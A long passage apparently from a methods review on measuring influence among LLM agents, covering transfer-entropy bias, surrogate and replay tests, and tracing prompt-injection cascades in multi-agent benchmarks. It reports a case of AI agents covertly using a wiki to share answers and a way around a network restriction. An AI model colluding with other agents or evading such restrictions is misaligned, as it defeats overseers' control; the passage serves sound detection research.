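Direction matters when CASPIAN identifies the origin of a cascade, because it picks the agent with the largest total of rescaled outgoing scores when the cascade begins. The true origin is the agent that received the manipulated instruction, memory item or tool result, so it is known from the benchmark's design and doesn't depend on CASPIAN's scores.

| Framework | Origin correct, TAMAS | Origin correct, ACIArena |
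|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| CrewAI | 79.4% | 78.9% |
| LLM Debate | 74.3% | 72.8% |

These figures cover only successful cascades, and Venkatesh and colleagues give none for MetaGPT. With five equally likely agents, a random guess would be right 20% of the time. A simple rule, such as choosing the agent that sent the most messages, would be a stricter comparison, but Venkatesh and colleagues report no other method's accuracy on this task.

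CASPIAN also identifies an amplifier, the agent whose output is reused by the most other agents, and a bridge, the agent that first carries the content across a boundary between roles, groups or channels. It correctly identified the amplifier in 69% to 81% of cascades and the bridge in 65% to 73%. Venkatesh and colleagues took the right answers from references in the execution logs, and when several agents fitted a role, they counted any of them as correct.

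They report that all three roles were correct in 33% to 51% of cascades. In all six settings, this figure equals the product of the three separate accuracies, truncated to three decimal places. For AutoGen on TAMAS, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 = 0.5094, and the reported figure is 0.509. The joint figures were probably multiplied rather than counted, because counted results would match the products this closely only if mistakes about the three roles were almost perfectly independent, which is unlikely when all three roles are identified from the same scores.

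The program can identify the right origin even when individual links are wrong. An agent that has received unusual content may write unusual messages, which could give it the largest total even if the program misidentifies the agents that responded. The closest test of the links compares the three strongest paths in the table with paths reconstructed from the logs. The overlap, measured as shared paths divided by all paths in either set, averaged 0.63 to 0.73. Some of this agreement comes from the mask, because a system with few possible links has few possible paths.

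### Small scores and chance

A single link's score is also hard to interpret because chance alone produces positive scores. If each new turn gets a weight of 10% in the covariances, the estimate is about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted turns. For two unrelated agents with one number per signal, the average score is then about 0.04 bits. With three numbers per signal, it is more than 0.3 bits before any adjustment for stability. A longer run doesn't reduce this error, since older turns keep losing weight in the estimate.

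Ince and colleagues describe a correction that removes much of this bias. After the correction, the scores of unrelated agents scatter around zero, so negative errors offset positive ones. CASPIAN prevents this by replacing every negative score with zero. This clipping is reasonable for one score, because true conditional information is never negative, but in a sum the remaining positive errors add up. If the scores of unrelated agents have a standard deviation of 0.05 bits around zero, clipping raises their average to 0.02 bits. In a group of ten fully connected agents, each agent has 36 outgoing scores across the four channels, so their expected total is 0.72 bits even if the agent influences no one. That total is six times the 0.116 bits in the scalar example.

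CASPIAN discards the masked links before scoring, so it cannot use them as negative controls. An analyst could instead score every link and apply the mask afterwards.

Ince and colleagues intended their estimate for permutation tests, which compare a score with scores from shuffled data. CASPIAN does not test individual links for significance, so a score of 0.116 bits could be well above the chance level for one pair of agents and below it for another.

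## Telling a score from chance

The chance level for a link depends on the length of the log and on how many categories and past steps the test uses, so an analyst has to work it out for each test.

### Why unconnected agents score above zero

Suppose X and Y each toss a fair coin for 50 turns and report "accept" for heads. X happens to accept on 15 of the 25 turns that follow an "accept" from Y, and on 11 of the 25 that follow a "reject". Leaving X's own past aside, the estimated information from Y is

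H(0.52) − ½ [H(0.60) + H(0.44)] = 0.019 bits.

The true value is 0, but the estimate would be 0 only if X had accepted equally often after both of Y's verdicts. A difference in either direction raises the estimate. Scores calculated from counts can't be negative, so chance errors don't cancel out.

Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, worked out how large these errors tend to be. If Y has no influence and the log is long, 2N times the score in nats follows a chi-squared distribution, where N is the number of usable rows. That distribution's mean equals its degrees of freedom, which here is the number of extra probabilities the forecast with Y has to estimate.

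To count them, let a and b be the numbers of categories for X and Y, and k and l the numbers of past steps. Without Y, the forecast needs a − 1 probabilities for each of X's aᵏ possible histories. With Y, it needs that many for each of Y's bˡ histories as well, so the difference is (a − 1)aᵏ(bˡ − 1). (Barnett and Bossomaier use the same history length for both agents, but the count works for different lengths too.) Dividing by 2N and converting to bits gives the average score of unconnected agents:

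bias ≈ (a − 1)(bˡ − 1)aᵏ / (2N ln 2) bits.

For two categories, l = 1 and N = 50, the bias is 0.029 bits at k = 1 and 0.115 bits at k = 3. For five categories and k = 2, with the same l and N, the formula gives 5.8 bits, which is higher than any possible score because the entropy of five categories is at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. The approximation fails here, and 50 rows are too few to support an estimate over 125 possible joint histories. Reducing the bias to 0.05 bits would take about 5,800 rows. The 200-turn screening log has the same problem when each forecast uses the last five verdicts of both agents, because the formula gives 3.7 bits for a quantity that cannot exceed 1 bit.

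Subtracting the bias gives a better idea of the size of a link, but chance scores also vary around their average, so a test needs the whole distribution. With two categories and one past step of each agent, the chi-squared approximation simplifies to

p = 2^(−N × score in bits).

A score of 0.05 bits is unremarkable after 50 turns (p = 0.18) but strong evidence of a predictive link after 200 (p = 0.001). *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022) derives the same test by comparing how probable the data are under two decision trees, one with the source and one without. The test is the categorical counterpart of the F-test on prices. The approximation requires a stationary process, a long enough history for X and several examples of each joint history.

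### What each surrogate keeps

Instead of relying on the formula, an analyst can make surrogates, which are altered copies of the log with the link from Y to X removed, and score each one in the same way. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (2017) describes the usual construction. Each of X's next steps stays attached to X's own history, and only the source's value changes. If m of S surrogates score at least as high as the real log, the p-value is

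p = (m + 1)/(S + 1).

Ties between the real score and the surrogate scores matter when an agent rarely changes its output. If Y always says "accept", every surrogate is identical to the real log, and this formula correctly gives p = 1. *infomeasure-rs* (2026), a software library for these measures, defines the p-value as the share of surrogates that score strictly higher than the real log. Taken literally, this would give p = 0 for the same agent.

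The surrogates also determine what the test is about, because the null hypothesis includes everything they assume:

| How to make the surrogate | What it keeps of Y's record | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle in time | How often Y gave each verdict | Y's verdicts are interchangeable across the whole run, given X's own past |
| Circular shift: move Y's record by a random number of turns and wrap the end round to the start | The order too, except at the join | Both records are stationary, and it does not matter how they line up |
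| Swap between runs: pair X with Y's record from another run | The whole record, including any trend | Y's record from the same run predicts X no better than Y's record from another run |

Shuffling suits a source whose verdicts don't depend on its earlier ones. If the test uses several past steps of Y, the analyst should shuffle whole histories, since shuffling single verdicts would also change which histories occur. Shuffling can produce false links when both agents tend to repeat themselves and the test conditions on too little of X's past. Long streaks in the two agents' verdicts may then coincide by chance, and the shuffled copies don't reproduce these coincidences because shuffling breaks up the streaks.

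A circular shift keeps the streaks in the source's record. *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) describes it as cutting that record at a random point and swapping the two parts. Shuffling can make the surrogates more stationary than the original data, and a circular shift avoids this, but the paper calls both methods naive. A circular shift also needs a long record. A ten-round debate allows only nine different shifts, so p cannot be below 0.1.

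Swapping records between runs works for short debates if there are many of them and they are alike in design and length. The swapped records still share anything that happens at the same turn in every run, such as a scheduled instruction, but they do not share an input that varies between runs. If X and Y read the same document in run 1 and a different one in run 2, Y's record from the same run will predict X better than its record from the other run, even if X never read Y.

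A conditional score needs more care because altering Y's record breaks its link with the third variable Z as well as with X. In simulations, *Partial Transfer Entropy on Rank Vectors* (2013) found that circular shifts detected fewer real links when the source depended on Z. One likely reason is that the shifted data contain combinations of Y and Z that never occur in the real log, which raises the bias of the surrogate scores. If Z has only a few values, shuffling Y among rows with the same value of Z preserves the link between Y and Z.

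Surrogates can also correct the bias. Their average score estimates it, and subtracting that average from the measured score gives the "effective value" in *infomeasure-rs*. The library also reports a standard error, which is the spread of the surrogate scores divided by the square root of their number. This error shrinks towards zero as the number of surrogates grows, however short the log is, so it is not a margin of error for the link.

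### When both agents drift

Shuffles and circular shifts can both fail badly when agents change their behaviour during a run. Suppose X and Y ignore each other, and each accepts half of the applications in the first half of a run and 10% in the second half. Y's last verdict helps predict X's next one because it helps indicate which half of the run the turn is in. With one past step of each agent, the transfer entropy from Y to X is 0.021 bits. In a log of 500 turns, that score has p = 0.0007, and in a longer log it would have an even lower p.

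*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Nikolaos Papadopoulos and Konstantinos Psannis, measures how often this happens. Their agents are reinforcement learners, not language models, and each learns by trial and error which of two actions earns more reward. To explore, an agent sometimes acts at random, with a probability that falls from 100% to 2% over the first 7,823 of 12,000 rounds. They used two games. In one, agents choose whether to contribute to a public good, and in the other, their reward depends on how many reach a goal together.

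Agents from separate runs had never met, so the true influence between them was zero. The test was run on 2,000 pairs of such agents per game, with 200 shuffled surrogates per pair and a 5% threshold. It falsely indicated influence for all 2,000 pairs in the public goods game and for 1,999 in the congestion game.

In a sample of 400 pairs from the public goods game, the false scores had a median of 0.0119 bits, and a cut-off high enough to remove them all would also have removed 21.7% of the real links. Even with one or two other drifting agents in the conditioning set, the test flagged every pair.

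Papadopoulos and Psannis then tried several remedies. A working test should flag about 5% of unconnected pairs.

| Test | Public goods, one learner per run | Public goods, four learners | Congestion, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole record | 100% | not reported | 99.95% |
| Circular shift | 100% | not reported | 98.2% |
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
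| Shuffle within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on the block and shuffle within it | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

The circular shift fails because it moves Y's exploratory period to a different part of the run, so the surrogates lose the shared timing that produced the score. Shuffling within blocks leaves each part of Y's record where it was and mixes only neighbouring rounds. In the example with the two halves, the surrogates would then score about 0.021 bits as well, and the real log would no longer stand out. (Other software offers "block permutation", which does the opposite. It keeps the order inside each block and shuffles the blocks, so it would not solve this problem.)

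Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks. The evidence for it is good but not uniform, since no remedy brought the rate of false links down to 5% in the public goods game with four learners. In smaller tests of 200 pairs, every setting from 16 to 256 blocks gave a rate of 5.5% or less, but eight blocks left 16.5% and four left 78%. Taking the change between successive actions also brought the rate to 5%, but that measures influence on changes in behaviour rather than on the behaviour itself.

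They also looked for the cause by changing the exploration schedule. The test still flagged every pair when the agents' schedules had different starting points or rates of decline. With exploration fixed at 2%, it flagged 23.5% of pairs, which suggests that learning itself makes behaviour drift. They then replaced the agents with simulated coins. When the chance of heads changed over time, the test flagged every pair, even if one coin's chance rose while the other's fell. When the chance stayed constant at the same overall average, it flagged 5.8%.

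### Drift in language-model agents

The coin experiment is the best reason to expect the same failure with language-model agents, because it involved no learning and no game. The test goes wrong whenever both agents' behaviour varies with time. Language-model agents' behaviour can vary during a run even though their weights normally stay fixed and nobody lowers their exploration rate round by round. Agents in a debate converge, agents on a project move from planning to checking, and long conversations become repetitive. Papadopoulos and Psannis did not measure how strong this drift is, so their rates of nearly 100% can't be used as estimates for language-model agents.

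The length of the log also makes a large difference. A false score of 0.0119 bits is overwhelmingly significant in 12,000 rounds but has p = 0.19 in 200 turns. In short logs from language-model agents, weak drift will therefore not produce a significant score, although strong drift can still produce false links.

Short logs also limit the remedies. Splitting a 200-turn conversation into sixteen blocks leaves about 12 turns in each, and behaviour must stay roughly constant within a block. When Papadopoulos and Psannis made the coins' chances change appreciably inside blocks, the false-link rate of the within-block shuffle rose from 6.5% to 31.75%. Surrogates that preserve slow changes in another way might help. *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* preserves the local mean and variance with wavelets, which break a series into short waves at different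 scales. That method suits prices and opinion scores better than verdicts, and Papadopoulos and Psannis did not test such surrogates.

Swapping between runs is probably the better choice for language-model agents, because developers can usually run the same task many times. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried a version of this, using 50 runs of the public goods game and 30 of the congestion game. They estimated transfer entropy separately at each round, averaged the estimates over the rounds, and swapped sources between runs to make the surrogates. The test flagged one of 30 unconnected pairs in the public goods game and two of 30 in the congestion game. Thirty tests are too few to show that this method beats the other remedies, but they do show that it avoids the near-total failure.

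Swapping can hide real influence when every run ends the same way. If Y persuades X to give the correct answer in every debate, Y's record from another debate predicts X as well as Y's record from the same debate, and the test detects no influence. The test works best on questions where different runs reach different answers.

### A test that could only succeed

Surrogates do not make a test valid if the analyst selected the data using the result being tested for. In September 2026, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that thousands of agents, which described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research, had used a small German wiki as a message board. The agents had posted about 18,000 times in six weeks to share answers and a way around a network restriction. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) used the published edit log to test whether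 different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time.

The test takes pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and counts how many involve two different agents. It then shuffles the agents' names across the edits 2,000 times and counts again. In the first version, Murtuza reused code that had already discarded pairs by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore involved different agents, and shuffling the names could only lower the count. The test gave p = 0.0005, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles, and would have given much the same result whatever the agents had done. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the count exactly equaled the number of pairs.

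The corrected test selects pairs without using the names. It also leaves out eight general pages, such as the front page, that nearly every visitor edits, and agents with fewer than five edits. Including those eight pages would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were made by different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data (p = 0.001), so edits by the same agent were clustered. The difference was in the same direction at all four activity thresholds that Murtuza tried.

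Murtuza attributes the clustering to agents making several edits in a row to their own pages. Because the names were shuffled across the whole wiki, the result could also reflect which pages each agent used, regardless of timing. Shuffling names only among the edits to each page would separate these two explanations.

Murtuza notes that the test has little power to detect coordination, so the corrected result is not evidence that the agents failed to coordinate. If all 606 agents had been equally active, about 99.8% of pairs in the shuffled data would have involved different agents, and the real figure could hardly have exceeded that. Murtuza also found communication between agents in 4,320 edits, 31.6% of the total.

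Even with more power, the test would measure coordination, not directed influence. It doesn't use the order of the two edits or condition on what either agent had done before, and swapping the two agents in a pair leaves the count unchanged. But the selection mistake is just as easy to make with transfer entropy. If an analyst picks the pairs of agents whose verdicts look most alike and then tests only those pairs on the same log, the p-values will be too low. The analyst should choose the pairs using the exposure graph or a separate set of runs.

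### Testing many links

A group of ten agents has 90 possible directed links. If no agent influences any other, testing each link at a 5% threshold still produces 4.5 false links on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false link is 99%.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 90 links it requires p ≤ 0.00056, which keeps the chance of any false link at or below 5%. A surrogate test then needs at least 1,799 surrogates per link, since the smallest p-value that S surrogates can give is 1/(S + 1). Papadopoulos and Psannis point out that with their 200 surrogates, which gave a minimum p-value of 0.005, no link could have passed this correction even if they had tested only 20 links.

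False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false links among those the analyst reports, usually to 5%. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the 90 p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position i at which

p ≤ 0.05 × i/90,

and reports the links up to that position. If the 12th p-value is 0.006, it passes, because its limit is 0.0067. With only 200 surrogates, though, at least nine links must reach the minimum p-value before the procedure can report any. A developer looking for one dominant agent with a few strong links would find nothing, however strong the links were.

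The procedure's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of dependence, but the 90 links among ten agents are all scored from the same ten records. Swapping records between runs can handle this dependence. For each surrogate, the analyst takes every agent's record from a different run, scores all 90 links and keeps the highest score. If no agent influences another, the highest score in the real log will exceed 95% of these maxima only 5% of the time, however the links depend on one another. This method works best when all the links have the same number of rows and categories, since otherwise the links with the most bias will usually produce the highest scores.

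Testing individual moments creates far more comparisons. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* calculated a score for each pair of fish at each moment and compared these scores with about 371 million surrogate values, ten times the number of real ones. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, nearly two million scores would pass by chance alone.

### Runs as the unit of evidence

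A low p-value from one long conversation shows that Y's messages predicted X's in that conversation, but not that the same two agents would behave that way again. Papadopoulos and Psannis ran one learning agent 100 times with identical settings and measured the mutual information between what it observed and what it did. The results ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits, nearly the full range possible.

Extra pairs from the same run don't solve this, because they share agents and events. Papadopoulos and Psannis therefore checked their main comparisons using one value per independent replication, and the same approach suits language-model agents. For each run, the analyst calculates the score from Y to X and checks whether it exceeds the median of that run's surrogates. Comparing the score with zero would be useless, since nearly every score is positive. If Y does not influence X, each run has roughly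 a 50% chance of exceeding its median, so the chance that at least nine of ten runs do is about 1.1%. With four runs, p is 0.0625 even if all four exceed their medians. If all the runs use the same task, the conclusion applies only to that task.

### Planting links to measure power

A test that never reports influence would make no false claims, so an analyst also needs to know which real links it would find. Papadopoulos and Psannis planted links in the records of agents that had never met. In each round, X's action became a copy of Y's previous action with probability c, and otherwise stayed as it was. They then counted how many of 200 pairs each test detected in the public goods game:

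| Copying probability c | Shuffle the whole record | Drop the first 8,000 rounds | Condition on the block | Shuffle within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no link) | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The whole-record shuffle reports a link whether or not one exists, which makes it seem perfectly sensitive. Of the three usable tests, shuffling within blocks detected the most weak links. Its comparison with dropping early rounds is less fair, because that test had a third of the data and the agents' actions varied less in the remaining rounds.

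The chi-squared approximation gives a rough guide to how much data a link requires. For two categories and one past step of each agent, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold takes about

N = 7 / (transfer entropy in bits).

Detecting the influence of a coin on an agent that copies it 70% of the time, a link of 0.119 bits, takes about 60 rows, and detecting a link of 0.01 bits takes 700. The results for the planted links agree with this estimate. At c = 0.08, the transfer entropy in the last 4,000 rounds was 0.00187 bits. The formula gives about 3,700 rows for a link of that size, and the test on those 4,000 rounds detected 82% of the links.

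An analyst can find the weakest link that a test detects between language-model agents by taking X and Y from separate runs and planting copies of Y's verdicts in X's record. The result applies to influence that looks like copying one turn later. Papadopoulos and Psannis studied agents whose influence on others changed slowly over the run. Shuffling within blocks detected only 43% of those links, compared with 57.5% when they dropped the early rounds, because the shuffled surrogates kept the slow change that carried the influence. If Y gradually persuades X during a long debate, the test that copes best with drift may be the most likely to miss that influence.

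## From prediction to cause: where the inference fails and how to check it

A link from Y to X that passes a well-chosen surrogate test is unlikely to be due to chance, but Y may still have had no effect on X. Researchers often confuse prediction with causation, which Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish. Transfer entropy measures how much knowing the source's state helps to predict the target, whereas a causal claim is about how much the target would change if someone changed the source.

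### Five assumptions

A predictive link supports a causal one only if all of these assumptions hold:

| Assumption | How it can fail with agents | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common driver | Both agents read a document that the log omits, or run on a model that misreads it in the same way | Score pairs that had no contact but received the same inputs |
| Adequate histories | The log leaves out X's private reasoning or standing instructions | Add the saved contexts and try several history lengths |
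| Correct timing | Y posted before X did, but after X had started its reply | End each row when the system assembled X's context |
| A stable process | The agents converge, or move from planning to checking | Compare early and late turns, and swap records between runs |
| A sound model | A linear regression misses a link that depends on a combination, or a scoring model predicts badly when text is masked | Plant known links, and simulate agents that ignore each other |

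Hidden common drivers are the hardest to rule out, because you can't tell from a log what it omits. The problem largely disappears if nothing else in the system affects the source. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) shows that when little directed information runs from the rest of a system into the source, the observed probabilities are close to those an experiment would give. The agent that reports coin tosses meets this condition, but agents that read and answer one another usually don't.

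### Copies of one model

Two copies of one model can predict each other without communicating. Suppose X and Y screen the same applications, with X one turn behind, and neither reads the other's verdicts. Half the applications are strong and half are weak. Both copies misread the same 10%, because models with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Y's verdict then predicts X's next verdict perfectly, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit.

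Conditioning on each application's true quality, strong or weak, lowers the score only to H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. In the earlier news-feed example, conditioning on the true result removed the whole score because the agents made independent mistakes. Here the agents make the same mistakes, and an application's true quality doesn't show whether the model misread it. A better control is to run a fresh copy of the model on each application many times and condition on its acceptance rate.

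Batra and colleagues found that copies of one model can come to agree without contact. Three copies answered each question and then reconsidered it for twelve rounds. Among groups that began divided, about 36% ended unanimous when the agents never saw one another's replies, compared with 94% to 99% when they debated. The agents that worked alone also tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. The study equates their three votes to between 1.70 and 2.10 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in whether they were correct.

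An analyst can measure this effect by running a second copy of Y on the same inputs and hiding its output from X. If the hidden copy predicts X as well as the real Y does, the predictive link doesn't require communication from Y to X.

### Acting on a forecast

Anticipation can reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose X ignores Y and decides its price one round ahead, choosing high or low with equal probability. Y guesses the decision from X's public comments, is right 90% of the time, and immediately sets its own price to match.

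If the log contains only prices, Y's price predicts X's next one, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is 0.531 bits. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 0 because Y is already responding to X's next decision by the time X's price appears. Y therefore appears to lead X, although Y is following X's plans.

X's plan existed before either price and affected both, so this is consistent with Granger's premise that the future cannot cause the past. Adding the plan to X's history reduces the score to 0, but the analyst can do this only if the log includes the plan. Changing Y's price in X's context would also reveal the mistake, because X's next price would stay the same.

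### What bits leave out

Influence can also exist without a predictive link. If an agent always gives X the same order and X always obeys, the order never varies, so it cannot help predict what X does. The only way to show that X would also follow a different order is to give it one.

A positive score doesn't measure how far the target moved. If Y's coin determines whether X raises its price by one cent or leaves it unchanged, the transfer entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the increase were $10.

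The score also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. X can be equally predictable whether another agent corrects its mistake or passes one on to it. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, debate was more accurate than the initial majority vote by about one percentage point at most, but the share of questions with unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after independent reflection.

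Calling an influence "persuasive" requires further evidence. X may adopt Y's position because Y's argument was convincing, because Y supplied a missing fact, or because X has instructions to follow Y.

### Replaying a decision

Replay tests a causal claim directly by running the target again with the source's message changed. It has four steps:

1. Restore the context that X had before the decision, including its instructions, memories, tool results and sampling settings.
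2. Sample X's reply many times with that context unchanged.
3. Remove or replace Y's message and sample the same number of replies.
4. Code all the replies by the same rule and compare the two conditions.

Suppose X adopts Y's position in 30 of 40 replies with the message and in 18 of 40 without it. The rates are 0.75 and 0.45, so the estimated effect is 0.30. Its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) = 0.104,

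which gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.50. The message probably made X more likely to adopt the position, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take about 160 replies per condition.

A single reply per condition would show very little. If X adopted the position with the message and rejected it without the message, the difference could easily be due to chance. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about a model's written reasoning, and studies causal influence by sampling many continuations instead of analysing one.

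Even 40 replies per condition describe only one decision, so a claim that Y generally influences X requires replays from many runs.

The comparison also doesn't show how many individual replies the message changed. A net effect of 0.30 could mean that the message turned 30% of replies towards Y's position and none away, or 55% towards it and 25% away. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to compare matched replies by changing the prompt while reusing the random numbers that produced the original output. This method requires control over how the model samples its words, and the matches depend on how the program turns random numbers into words.

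### Why the unchanged context needs replaying

The effect of removing the message should be measured against replays of the unchanged context, where X adopts Y's position 75% of the time. Removing the message lowers that rate to 45%, an effect of 0.30. Using the recorded run as the baseline would treat adoption as 100% and give an effect of 0.55. That comparison is unfair because analysts often choose to replay a decision because X adopted Y's position in it.

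Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, measured this background variation in 30 games of Werewolf, where players try to identify and vote out hidden opponents. They restored each game to the start of a day and replayed it without changing any wording. Other players' votes still differed from the original day 14.2% of the time. The model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness.

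When one speaker's messages used simpler language, about 16.3% of the other players' votes differed from the original. The estimated effect of the simpler language is only 2.1 percentage points (interval −0.7 to 4.8), which is the increase over the unchanged replays. Without those replays, all of the differences could easily have been attributed to the wording.

A run that failed by bad luck may succeed when repeated, so success after replacing an action doesn't prove that the original action was at fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies failures by single agents that use tools, accounts for this in its score. It replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times, then does the same with the original action. The score is the difference in success rates.

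The method also re-executes the earlier actions and checks that every observation matches the record exactly, which is possible because its environments are deterministic. Restoring a conversation can be less exact. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) notes that it replayed one model through an outside service whose configuration may have differed from the original. A difference that affects both conditions equally doesn't bias the comparison, but the result may no longer describe the agent in the log.

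### Choosing what replaces the message

The measured effect depends on what the analyst means by "without Y's message." Deleting the message may leave a reply without the question it answers, as in text scoring. Deletion can also renumber the remaining entries, as it did in some replays in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*.

Replacing a message with a blank or a placeholder keeps the structure intact, but the new input may be unlike anything the agent normally sees, and that could itself change the agent's behaviour. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2019 warning by Ryan Lowe and colleagues against blanking messages.

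Batra and colleagues compared two ways of removing a peer's message. One replaced it with neutral filler, and the other kept the model's attention layers from accessing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking attention reduced the preference for the peer's answer 1.32 times as much as filler did. The ratio was 1.17 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B, which has other layers that can carry the message forward. The measured effect of the same message therefore depends on how it is removed.

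Rewriting a message keeps it natural, but it may change more than intended. Li and colleagues tried to vary a message's politeness without changing its meaning. Two researchers then checked 13 messages rewritten to be indirect, and both judged the meaning intact in only one. (Their judgements of meaning often differed, so the true number of failures is uncertain.)

The most natural replacement is usually another message Y could have sent. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that fixes the conversation up to a decision and samples alternative messages for one agent. This shows whether it mattered that Y sent this message rather than another likely one. If Y nearly always makes the same argument, the alternatives will be almost identical and the effect will be close to zero. The analyst then has to write a different message by hand.

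Replacing one message can also miss the influence of several messages that make the same point. Suppose Y and a third agent, W, send X the same argument, and adoption rises from 45% to 75% whether X receives one message or both. Removing either message alone changes nothing because the other remains, but removing both lowers adoption by 30 percentage points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide such effects. A Shapley value averages an item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added, so Y and W would each receive 15 percentage points. These values divide credit for the combined effect and don't predict the effect of removing one message, which is zero here.

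### The next reply and the rest of the conversation

A replay can stop after X's next reply or continue to the end of the conversation, and the results may differ. Suppose removing Y's message lowers the share of replays in which X immediately adopts the position from 75% to 45%, but W makes the same argument two rounds later. By the end, X may have adopted the position in 90% of replays with or without Y's message. The message then made X adopt the position sooner without changing how often X held it at the end. In another conversation, X's adoption could persuade W, and the effect could grow.

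| What the replay generates again | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| X's next reply | The immediate effect on X in that context | Misses later corrections and indirect effects |
| X's later replies, with other speakers' messages as recorded | The later effect on X if the others had said the same things | Others may respond to something X no longer said |
| Every agent's later messages | The total effect on the conversation | Adds random variation and costs more |

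*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses the intermediate design for conversations between users and chatbots. It replaces one of the chatbot's earlier replies with a neutral placeholder, then regenerates the chatbot's later replies while keeping the user's messages as recorded. The paper therefore describes the measured effect as conditional on those messages.

Removed content can also return if the conversation continues. Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times they have to resample a model's reasoning before the sentence's content no longer appears. The same measure could show whether a group of agents would have reached Y's argument without Y.

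Longer replays cost more because every later message requires another call to a model. Li and colleagues played 1,445 game days to compare three levels of language complexity with the unchanged control. They reduced cost and noise by reusing the model's replies up to the speaker's first altered message.

Replaying only the next reply can also require many replies when there are many links. In a group of ten agents that all read one another, testing each of the 90 links at one decision per target takes 3,600 replies with a message removed and 400 with the context unchanged. Repeating this for 20 rounds would take 80,000 replies. The analyst can use transfer entropy or a Granger test to choose which links to replay first, as long as they also replay some low-scoring links to find out what the tests miss.

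### Interventional information flow

Ay and Polani's information flow applies the idea of intervention to a score in bits. For a fixed context s,

I(Y→X | do(s)) = Σ p(y | do(s)) p(x | do(y, s)) log₂ [ p(x | do(y, s)) / p̄(x) ].

The sum runs over every message y and every response x. The notation do(y, s) means that an experimenter sets Y's message and the context instead of waiting for them to occur. The term p̄(x) is the probability of response x, averaged over the messages Y would send in that context. Averaging the result over contexts gives an overall score.

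*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains why having the experimenter set Y's message removes false links from common drivers. Whatever would normally have caused the message no longer determines it, so any remaining relation between the message and X's response comes from the message's effect.

In the worked replay, suppose Y sends the message half the time in that context. X then adopts the position 60% of the time overall, and the information flow is

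H(0.60) − ½ [H(0.75) + H(0.45)] = 0.069 bits.

The flow is 0.024 bits if Y sends the message 10% of the time and 0 if Y always sends it, but the effect of the message on X is 30 percentage points in all three cases. Because the formula uses Y's own message probabilities, information flow is also zero for an influential agent that never varies, unless the experimenter chooses different probabilities. Replay results should therefore include the two adoption rates, even if the analyst also reports a score in bits.

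*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) also objects that an intervention disturbs the system, so it may not measure how much information flows when nobody interferes. This matters most when the replacement message is one Y would never send.

It is sometimes possible to calculate interventional probabilities from a log. Suppose half the applications are weak, and Y sends X a warning for 80% of the weak ones and 20% of the strong ones. X rejects them at these rates:

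| Application | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 70% |
| Strong | 40% | 20% |

In the log, X rejects 80% of applications with a warning and 30% of those without one, a gap of 50 percentage points. But most warnings are about weak applications, which X would often reject anyway. If weak and strong applications are weighted equally, the rejection rates are 65% with a warning and 45% without one, so the effect of a warning is 20 percentage points.

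This calculation is called back-door adjustment. It works only if the log records every common driver of the warning and the rejection, and if every combination of those drivers' values occurs both with and without a warning. If Y warned X about every weak application and no strong ones, the log would contain no weak applications without a warning. Lizier and Prokopenko had this problem with a cellular automaton that never produced some of the combinations they needed, so they had to use their knowledge of its rules instead.

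In reinforcement learning, as Denamganaï recounts, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019) compared an agent's behaviour after receiving a message with its average behaviour over the messages the sender might have sent. They used the difference during training as a reward for influencing others. In the worked replay, with the message sent half the time, adoption is 75% after the message and 60% on average, a difference of 15 percentage points.

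### Experiments that vary the agents or their messages

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied which models took part in a group. In their naming game, 24 agents had to choose among three meaningless labels. Each turn, one randomly chosen agent said a label, and another added it to its memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. The researchers used equal numbers of large, medium and small models from one family and started each model with a memory full of its own label.

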